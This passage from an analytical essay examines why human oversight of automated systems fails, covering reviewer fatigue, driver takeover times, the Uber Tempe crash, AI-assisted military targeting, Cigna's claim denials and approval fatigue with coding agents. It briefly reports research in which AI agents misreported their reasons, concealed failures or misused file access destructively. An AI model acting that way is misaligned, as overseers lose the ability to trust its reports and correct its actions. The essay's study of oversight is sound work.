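| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer could handle 25 reviews, 42% of the dangerous actions got through if the guard escalated 64% of all actions, compared with 57% if it escalated everything. The 42% includes dangerous actions that the guard allowed on its own as well as those that the tired reviewer approved. This was the safest setting, but it still overworked her, since 64% of 125 actions is 80 reviews, more than three times her capacity.

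These results come from a simulation, and Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. In the model, fresh reviewers make no mistakes, unlike real ones, and tired reviewers never recover after a break. Two-thirds of the test actions counted as dangerous because they needed approval or blocking. The share would probably be much smaller on an ordinary working day, so a hospital or software company could not use 64% as a target.

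The result also depends on how well the guard chooses which actions to send to the reviewer. If it chose at random, sending all of them would be safest, because even the exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five. Sending fewer helps only because the actions the guard doesn't send are safer, on average, than those it does.

### Learning when to defer to a person

A fixed threshold takes account of the case but not of who will receive it. Research on "learning to defer" trains the machine to compare its own likely performance with the person's. In its simplest form, the machine should ask if

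machine's chance of error × cost of an error > person's chance of error × cost of an error + cost of asking

Suppose a program that reads X-rays has a 20% chance of misjudging an image. If the radiologist on duty has a 10% chance of misjudging it, the program should refer the image to her, provided that this doesn't take too much time. If she is at the end of a long shift and her chance of error has risen to 30%, the program should judge the same image itself.

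Most work in this field assumes that the person's error rate stays constant. *Oversight Has a Capacity* describes two systems that make more realistic assumptions. FALCON models the person's reliability as declining with fatigue, using curves from psychology. DeCCaF keeps each person's error rate constant but limits how many cases each person can receive, and it gives more weight to errors with worse consequences.

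A workload limit keeps the doctor from being overloaded, but some hard cases may still not reach her. If 30 patients would benefit from her judgement and she has time for 20, the system has to decide the other ten. It can at least select the ten for whom a mistake would do the least harm, which is better than selecting them by order of arrival.

The method also requires knowing who was right in the past. A later biopsy may show whether the program or the radiologist read an X-ray correctly, so a designer can compare their records. No later test shows whether the fit woman of seventy or the unhealthy man of fifty should have had the last bed. A system could learn to predict what doctors would choose, but that would not show whether they chose well. Turan had three AI personas label the 125 software actions, and even on these they agreed only moderately. A cautious persona labeled 45 safe and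 a pragmatic one 87. The personas were language models standing in for human reviewers, so the figures only suggest how far people might disagree.

### The hard cases that the agent keeps

An agent can escalate a case only if something in its score marks the case as hard. In the firefighting experiment, the score for a rescue contains the time until collapse, the temperature and the victim's distance from the fire, but nothing about who the victim is. TNO's first triage agent had a similar limitation because it escalated only ties. An image classifier that mistakes snow for a wolf may also be highly confident, in which case a confidence threshold would not catch the error.

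The score may also not measure how little the agent knows. When the firefighting team chooses between searching and fighting the fire, a building with one known victim always scores above 5.0, while a building with an unknown number of victims scores at most 4.8. The more autonomous agent would therefore hand over the decision if it knew that one person was inside, but keep it if it did not know how many people were. The formula reproduces how sensitive people found each situation on average, and they apparently found one known victim more troubling than an unknown number. A designer who wanted a person to decide when the agent knows little would have to add a separate rule.

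This approach can also send decisions to the operator when she has the least time to make them. In the rescue formula, the score rises as the building comes closer to collapse, from 3.97 with 50 minutes left to 5.47 with 20. That is a sensible measure of how much is at stake, but it means the more autonomous agent would make the early rescue decisions alone and start asking the operator when less than half an hour of game time remained, which is under three minutes of real time. Unusual conditions can also push many cases over the threshold at once, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's requests for confirmation.

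The cases that reach the doctor take longer than the ones the agent removes. Suppose that 20 of her 25 patients an hour need one minute each and the other five need six minutes each, for a total of 50 minutes. If the agent takes over the 20 easy patients, she has 80% fewer decisions but only 40% less work. A manager who looked only at the number of decisions might give her five times as many patients, and the hard cases among them would then need two and a half hours of her attention every hour.

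Harder decisions are probably more tiring as well, though the evidence for this is thin. In the firefighting experiment, the rating of experienced control, which covers things like keeping an overview and coping with time pressure, was the weakest of the five measures in 26% of cases with the less autonomous agent and 12% with the more autonomous one. Verhagen and colleagues attribute this to the higher mental demands on participants and expect training to help. However, participants with the less autonomous agent also had more decisions to make, so the comparison can't show whether the strain came from the difficulty of the decisions or their number. In Turan's model, every review is equally tiring. If hard ones tire people faster, a guard that gets better at removing easy cases will also reduce the number of reviews its operator can do well.

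A hospital can look for cases that the agent should have sent to a doctor by having someone check a random sample of the cases it kept. The sample needs to be large, because if 2% of the kept cases should have gone to a doctor, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. The checks also use up attention that escalation was supposed to save, and they come too late to help the patients in the sample.

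### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Armed forces have the strongest reasons to let machines filter decisions, and they may do the most harm if the filter fails. Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web, which POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes as a series of connected systems. It will link sensors such as radars and drones to "deciders", who judge what the sensors have found, and to "effectors", which include aircraft, artillery and cyber attacks. The government has announced £1 billion for the project and promised a first version in 2026 and delivery in 2027.

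The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, which sets out the ministry's needs for industry, tells suppliers to "assume automation" and to design for operations at machine speed. It calls for software that identifies targets from all available data, ranks them and presents them to staff, who check that an attack would comply with the rules of engagement. The document also requires people to stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means that people assist while something else decides. The ministry probably meant that the AI should assist, since the accompanying scenario has human operators validate its output, but suppliers need clear wording about who makes the decisions.

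In this design, people approve targets, but the software largely determines which targets they see. If the software leaves out a real threat, nobody responds to it, and if it includes a civilian building, the operator has to notice the mistake. The published documents do not go as far as making human approval the exception. POST reports that British policy requires meaningful human control and that Britain does not currently use lethal weapons that act without human involvement.

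Charles Clover of the Financial Times, quoted in the blog post *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), reported that after rapid advances in drone warfare, some officials were pressing for human involvement in targeting to become optional. Al Carns, speaking as armed forces minister, said that there must always be a human in the loop, but indicated that machines might make targeting decisions themselves in exceptional circumstances.

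Supporters' main argument for the Digital Targeting Web is speed. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by the defence think tank RUSI in November 2026, reports that the project's leaders want to sense, decide and act "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries" by 2030. An enemy who finds and strikes targets faster could destroy British forces while their commanders were still comparing reports. Supporters also point to the volume of data. Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) quotes Sir Richard Barrons, a retired general who helped write Britain's defence review. He told MPs that nobody could manage such a network without AI, and described it as "supervised by clever people". Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, add that AI frees people for more complex operations, though they want mandatory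 testing and more openness about how the forces use it. Drone Wars, which campaigns against such systems, fears that ministers will put speed before care.

The argument from speed is much stronger for some targets than for others. In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a ship detects drones approaching a British base on an island and destroys some of them. People at a headquarters then confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot down the rest. Stopping to ask a person a needless question there could lead to deaths on the base, and a drone over open sea is unlikely to be carrying civilians. In another example, radar picks up a suspected tank, a reconnaissance drone confirms its position, and the system matches it to the best weapon nearby. The example ends before anyone decides whether to fire. A few minutes' delay might let the tank escape, but a family could be sheltering beside it, and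 a score that covered only the vehicle would not alert a commander to them. The two situations need different thresholds for asking a person, because one strict enough for the tank would be too slow for the drones.

RUSI recommends exercises at realistic scale to test whether the systems share data properly and improve battlefield results. Organisers could use the same exercises to test whether the software passes the right decisions to a person. They could hide simulated civilians and friendly troops among the targets, then record how many of those cases the software passed on and how long the person had left to decide.

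## Taking over from a machine that has been acting alone

The time a person has left to decide is shortest when the machine has already started to do the wrong thing. In a takeover, a person resumes a task that the machine has been doing alone. She has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it, all before the harm becomes irreversible:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time until the harm is irreversible

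Researchers who study automated driving call the time available to take over the "time budget". Suppose a car is driving itself at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, and something blocks the lane 100 metres ahead. Hard braking stops the car in about 22 metres, so the driver has 78 metres, or 3.9 seconds, before she must brake. If she needs one second to notice the obstacle, one to understand that the car isn't going to stop, half a second to choose braking over swerving and half a second to move her foot, she stops with 18 metres to spare.

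If she looks at her phone for two seconds first, she hits the obstacle at full speed. Even if the four steps take 4.2 seconds, only 0.3 seconds too long, the car is still going at more than half its original speed when it hits.

### Why watching makes people slow

People who have only been watching a machine tend to need longer for every step. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this happens in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over if it fails. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. Making them write down readings doesn't help much, because they can copy figures without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until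 the fault is too large to correct.

Understanding takes longer because the operator has lost situation awareness. People who run a plant by hand keep track of its current state and what they expect it to do next. Bainbridge notes that they may come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up this awareness. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act on very little information.

Skill also fades without practice. An experienced operator can change a setting with a few well-timed adjustments, but after months of monitoring she may overshoot and have to correct herself, as an inexperienced operator does. She then can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her last adjustment. Takeovers tend to happen when something unusual has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary day. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable automated systems may need the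 most spending on operator training. She suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator.

Bainbridge built this argument from other people's research. Endsley and Kiris tested part of it in 1995 with a navigation task in which people used an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, until it failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People lost less awareness when they had more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they went from working actively with information to receiving it passively. This suggests that telling operators to pay attention will not be enough, because someone who looks at a screen all day can still take in less than someone who has to choose the route.

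One possible remedy is to automate only part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved. In TNO's divided triage arrangement, the doctor also had cases of her own, but most of the professionals still struggled to keep an overview of the agent's cases.

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) applies similar reasoning to newer AI systems in medicine, journalism, defence and other fields. It warns that reducing people to clicking buttons makes them complacent and erodes their situation awareness, and that long use of automation weakens their skills. The paper reviews existing research and does not test the links it proposes between these problems.

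### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from a warning or a critical event on the road to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The 520 average times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

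Drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over when experimenters gave them more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain that people don't always take over as fast as they can. A driver with time to spare may check her mirrors and adjust her position first. They cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers given 3 seconds took 1.14 seconds on average, and those given 7 seconds took 3.04. The second group was slower but had almost 4 seconds left, while the first had less than 2.

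Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time. In the blocked-lane example, that delay would turn a safe stop into a crash. Looking at something that didn't need to be held added only 0.29 seconds. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that moving the arms back to the controls can take longer than perceiving and processing the warning. In a handful of studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to warnings by sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. Age made no consistent difference.

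Drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first, but people get little practice at taking over from a machine that rarely fails. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, so the overall average may underestimate how long a driver needs when their car fails for the first time.

The averages are a poor guide to the rare, very slow responses that cause crashes. They exclude drivers who never responded, and only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend a safe time budget. However, they found that average times and their spread rose together, so conditions that slow the typical driver probably also produce more very late responses.

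### Fast takeovers and good ones

Takeover time ends when the driver first brakes or steers, even if she does the wrong thing. Several studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, with severe braking or steering. A driver who swerves before checking the next lane may respond a second sooner but hit another car. Researchers need other measures to judge the quality of a takeover, such as how close the car came to a collision and how violently it braked or turned.

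Radlmayr and Bengler reviewed eleven studies and found that larger time budgets led to slower but better takeovers. They judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. In another review, Walch and colleagues considered 10 seconds adequate. Liang (2025) also associates larger time budgets with slower and better takeovers, but credits both findings to Zhang and colleagues, who measured only how long takeovers took. The evidence on quality is therefore thinner than the 129 studies might suggest.

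The difference between speed and quality may also help explain why, in the 2026 driving experiment, people who reacted more slowly to a failure felt more in control. Some may have used the extra time to work out what was happening, though the correlation doesn't show that they did.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs a fatal crash in which the operator of a self-driving car did not take over in time. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was on its second lap of a set route in Tempe, Arizona, and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Uber required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the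 brake, and take over in an emergency. A woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly and predicts no collision | Looking down |
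| 1.5 | Detects an object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

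The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing steadily towards the car's lane. Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It expected the operator to handle real emergencies during that second, but the software didn't alert the operator when the second began.

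The operator failed at the first step, noticing. Investigators found that nothing blocked her view and that the streetlights lit the woman's path well enough. After looking up, the operator took about a second to understand, decide and begin to steer. That was faster than the averages in the simulator studies, but she had looked up too late. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help, since even the fastest average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' collection took more than three times as long.

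An attentive driver would have had little time to stop, but enough. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the point of collision. The NTSB calculates that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time. That limit seems slightly cautious, because the NTSB apparently subtracts the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed. Stopping would have taken about 21 metres, which left 53 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, in which to start braking.

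The NTSB describes the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times with the software in control. But her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The accident therefore doesn't show whether someone who was trying to watch the road would also have failed to see the pedestrian. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

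Uber had also made it less likely that anyone would notice a hazard. About five months before the crash, it had started sending out one person per car instead of two. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Keeping hands and feet near the controls shortens only the last step of a takeover, so it can't help an operator who hasn't seen the danger.

Uber also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo's simulations suggest that the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Zhang and colleagues' model predicts that a driver who is looking away from the road with her hands free needs 2.15 seconds on average to take over in an urgent situation. That would have left about 0.35 seconds, too little to stop the car. In the simulations, Volvo's automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions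 of the pedestrian's movements.

After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's safety systems on and limited its tests to 25 mph. At that speed, a driver 74 metres from an obstacle has about 6 seconds before she must brake, compared with 2.7 seconds at the speed of the Tempe car.

### Taking over from a software agent

A driver who looks up from her phone can learn most of what she needs to know by looking at the road. An engineer who takes over from an agent that has been editing files and running programs for an hour can see the current state of the work, but she also has to find out how it got there. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that she needs to know the agent's goal, its plan, its progress and what it has already done. She may have to read its written reasoning, the tools it chose, the inputs it gave them and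 its messages to other programs. This material is long, and parts of it may change or disappear while the agent works.

Suppose the agent takes an action every five seconds and the engineer notices after 40 minutes that something is wrong. By then it has taken 480 actions, and checking them at 20 seconds each would take her 2 hours and 40 minutes. She could start with the agent's summary, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misreported their reasons or concealed failures. She also has to find out which later actions depended on the first mistake. If the fiftieth action was wrong, any of the 430 after it may need correcting.

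Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the attention, judgement and skill that supervision needs. Their position paper draws on existing research, some of it closer to the claim than the rest. They cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers became distant from the code they had to review and found it hard to fix even simple problems. Other developers have described supervising agents as dull and said they struggle to stay engaged. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with help from a language model.

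The developer study supports the claim that supervisors take shortcuts and lose track of the work. It is weaker evidence that supervision has made them less skilled, because showing that would require comparing the same people before and after a long period of supervising agents. The essay writers were using AI to produce their own text, so their results are even weaker evidence about overseeing an agent. Bainbridge's account of fading skill makes a loss of skill plausible, but it is uncertain how fast this happens to people who supervise software agents.

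Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The driving studies offer some support for adaptation, since people took over faster the second time. But those drivers had practised recently, and an engineer whose agent seldom fails in a way she can see will get little practice.

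Mitchell and colleagues suggest that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI to stay in practice, much as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to spend part of each shift on manual control. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the supervisor catches them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. An organisation could reduce this loss of trust by telling supervisors that it plants errors, pointing out each one after the test and making sure none takes effect.

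### When the agent can wait

People can often stop software without causing harm, which is less true of a moving car. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are cheap and simple to stop. If a process can safely be left for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thought that nobody should build the process.

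Much software work is in the safer group. The engineer can pause her agent and, if she needs to, spend 2 hours and 40 minutes reading the record. If she has kept earlier versions of the files, she can also restore one from before the mistake. To do that, she needs to know only when the work was last sound, so she can leave most of the 480 actions unread. Mitchell and colleagues favour a related method in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all its changes together for review.

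This is a good answer to the claim that people are always too slow to correct software agents, but some actions can't be undone. Mitchell and colleagues list risks that include agents making unauthorised payments, sending out sensitive information and publishing private data. Restoring old files can't take back information that someone has already read. For actions like these, the time budget may run out as soon as the agent acts, unless it has to stop and ask for approval first.

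A pause also helps only once somebody notices the problem or a rule stops the agent automatically. If an agent puts a wrong figure in a report and nobody notices the error for a week, people may already have made decisions based on it. Restoring the file corrects the figure, but the engineer still has to find everyone who used the wrong one.

In the emergency unit, a pause is itself harmful, because patients get worse while they wait. If the doctor stops the triage agent after 15 minutes, she may still be able to move a patient from the ward to a free intensive care bed, but she can't undo the 15 minutes he went without the treatment he needed.

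## Human approval at high volume in war, insurance and software

A common safeguard for actions that cannot be undone is to make the machine wait for a person's approval. The person does not have to intervene quickly, because nothing happens until they answer. But the safeguard works only if their answer depends on what they are approving, and someone who has to approve hundreds of actions may stop looking at them. Approval fatigue is this decline in attention over many requests, until approving becomes a reflex.

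An outsider judging whether people control the AI systems whose actions they approve would want to know how many approvals they gave, how many people shared the work, how long each approval took, what information they had and how often they refused. Some of this is public for the wars in Iran and Gaza, an American health insurer and programmers who use AI agents, but not all of it is public for any of them.

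### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by the US in the first 38 days.

American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can also list possible targets, rank them and propose how to attack each one. A Pentagon official quoted by Klare said commanders could now identify a target and attack it within a single system. The military says people always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to Briefly's *The Pentagon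 Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets*.

The number of reviewers this would take depends on how long they spend on each target:

reviewers working at any moment = targets per day × hours per review ÷ 24

If each target takes an hour to review, reviewing 1,000 targets a day requires about 42 people working at all times, or 125 people in eight-hour shifts, with no idle time. A sensible plan would keep reviewers busy 70% of the time, which means having about 60 on duty at once. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) cites an estimate that the campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, which would need 13 to 21 fully occupied reviewers at once.

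These are small numbers for the US military. An hour's review was possible even at the pace of the bombing, provided enough people were assigned to it. But the Pentagon had been cutting teams that might have helped. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that teams working to reduce civilian harm had shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, went from ten people to one. Working nonstop for 24 hours, that person would have had about 86 seconds to review each of 1,000 targets.

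The calculation assumes that reviewers started work when the bombing did, which is probably wrong for many targets. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), analysts add fixed sites to a target list over years, military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spreading this last review over 48 hours would halve the number of people needed at once. Mobile missile launchers that appear during the war don't go through this advance review.

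The Pentagon has not said how many people approved the first day's strikes, how long they took or how many proposals they turned down. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time available for review was "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that the Pentagon hopes eventually to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If each target took one reviewer an hour, keeping up would require 1,000 reviewers working at once, and staffing would become an obstacle.

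### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ, but most exceed 150, including at least 120 children. O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, so most of what the public knows about its investigation comes from officials who talked to journalists.

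Those officials describe a failure that began years before the war. According to Torpey's summary of what they told Bloomberg, US databases listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, new walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base next door, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators saw the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

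A separate inquiry by the UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the Minab strike and another the same day, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

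AI's part in the strike is much less certain. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people. They said the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that this site would have come from a list compiled over decades. Officials quoted by the New York Times also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review had told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and that Maven had recommended it as a target for the first day. They said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old records or contradictions, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

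These accounts can both be true. One person can leave a wrong record in a database, and another can fail to check it because he thinks the software already has. But the public evidence does not show whether an AI model ranked the school as a target or whether Maven mostly passed along an entry from the old list. It also does not show who approved the strike, what that person saw on the screen, or whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images. The evidence therefore does not support claims that AI chose the school or that it played no part.

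More time alone might not have saved the school. Albergotti points out that reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare satellite photographs had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Studying the database entry for an hour would not have shown them the error, but a few minutes with a recent image could have. So could an internet search, since the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. The calculation of 42 reviewers is therefore of little use in judging control unless the reviewers have a source of information independent of the record they are checking.

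The military was supposed to have done some of this checking earlier. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a documentary that internal rules required fully developed targets to be revalidated every three to five years. He said analysts had repeatedly warned senior staff that many records had gone years without review. If he is right, the people approving strikes in February were relying on a check that senior staff knew was often not being done.

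### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for how long a military approval takes, about 20 seconds per target, comes from an earlier war, in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call of Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The main check before approval was that the target was a man. The 20-second figure came from one officer, who described himself as a "stamp of approval" and said he approved dozens of targets a day.

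According to the officers, the army had examined a sample and knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or a police officer whose phone use resembled a fighter's, which were among the errors the officers described. Twenty seconds was enough time to check the target's sex, but that check could detect only a small part of the errors.

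The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It said its software helped analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that its rules required them to examine every target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Those rules don't show what analysts did under pressure to produce targets, which is what the officers described. Records of review times and refusals could settle the matter, but the military provided neither in its reply. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own work, and other units may have taken longer.

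### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The numbers are better for insurance, because a company's software records when its employees sign something. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation that drew on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. It reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

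The system, called PXDX, was much simpler than a modern AI model. It checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one Cigna accepted for the treatment. If not, it put the claim in a batch for a doctor to sign. Under the laws of many states, a doctor is supposed to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to sign 50 denials, without opening the patients' files.

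At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one doctor. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. The records showed that one doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, which would take roughly 20 hours at the average speed.

The 1.2-second average alone doesn't rule out spot-checking. Doctors who read one claim in a hundred for two minutes, and none of the others, would have the same average. Such checks could show whether the list of diagnoses was causing bad denials, though the former employees described nothing of the kind.

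Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures and that it automatically paid most of the claims in the process. It also said the review did not deny anybody care because it took place after treatment. This is a fair point about urgency, since a claim can wait a week without harming anyone's health, but it also weakens any excuse based on time pressure. Patients still had to pay if the denial stood, and ProPublica found an internal estimate that only about 5% of them would appeal.

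In May 2023 a committee of the House of Representatives asked Cigna for information about the system, and in July patients sued in a federal court in California. They argued that their plans had promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead. Since January 2025, a California law has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny a claim as medically unnecessary. But Cigna already had doctors signing the denials, so the law will not change much unless regulators also look at what the people signing read.

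### Approving what coding agents do

Programmers who use AI agents face the same demand many times an hour, because an agent may stop for approval before each file it edits or program it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026, across 13 products. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack the system, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

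Zhong and colleagues judged that the user's review, or its absence, contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), so the agent never had to ask. They attribute this to approval fatigue, since an agent that asks each time can make hundreds of requests in one session. In 31 reports, the agent did ask, but the user couldn't tell from the request what would happen. In a typical case, the agent asked permission to run a setup script. The command looked routine, but approving it would run whatever the script contained.

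Such a programmer is in much the same position as a military reviewer with an old database entry. Reading the command more carefully will not reveal what is inside the script. Blaming "fatigue" can therefore be misleading, because even a well-rested person has no good way to tell which requests to refuse when the prompts are uninformative. After a few days of such prompts, she may also correctly conclude that reading them is a waste of time.

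The 80 reports are 28% of the collection, but they do not show that automatic approval is more dangerous than approving each action, because that depends on how common automatic approval is among all users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. If users of other products behave similarly, automatic approval is about as common in the reports of damage as in ordinary use. The comparison is rough, because most of the reports concern other companies' products and many do not record the user's settings. Still, it suggests that approving actions one by one may protect people less than they suppose.

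Anthropic's data also show that experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude Code does between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic interprets the difference as people moving from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

That is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while someone on automatic approval has to interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. People whose agent deleted their work in the first week may quit before they become experienced users. Anthropic did not measure whether the interruptions came before any damage. By January 2026, the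 longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted over 45 minutes, which is longer than Bainbridge thought people could stay attentive to a machine that rarely requires intervention.

In another 2026 article, about a feature called auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of the requests they do see. Of the figures an outsider would want, the rate at which people refuse is the hardest to find. An approval rate of 93% would be exactly right if 93% of the requests were harmless, so it doesn't prove that users click reflexively.

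If ten of 100 requests are harmful, a careful user who refuses seven of those ten and approves everything else has a refusal rate of 7%. A user who refuses seven requests at random has the same refusal rate but stops only 0.7 harmful requests on average, and so has a tenth as much control.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking people for approval less often and showing them more of what an agent has done. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files while it works. At the end, the user sees which files the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. YoloFS still asks before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password file, since nobody can undo a leak.

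They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the job, and they stayed in the holding area for the user to judge. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as without the system and needed its user less. A user would therefore still have had the chance to reject the bad changes, but the tests don't show whether she would have spotted them in a long list at the end of the day, where one careless click accepts everything at once.

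### Has approval become a formality?

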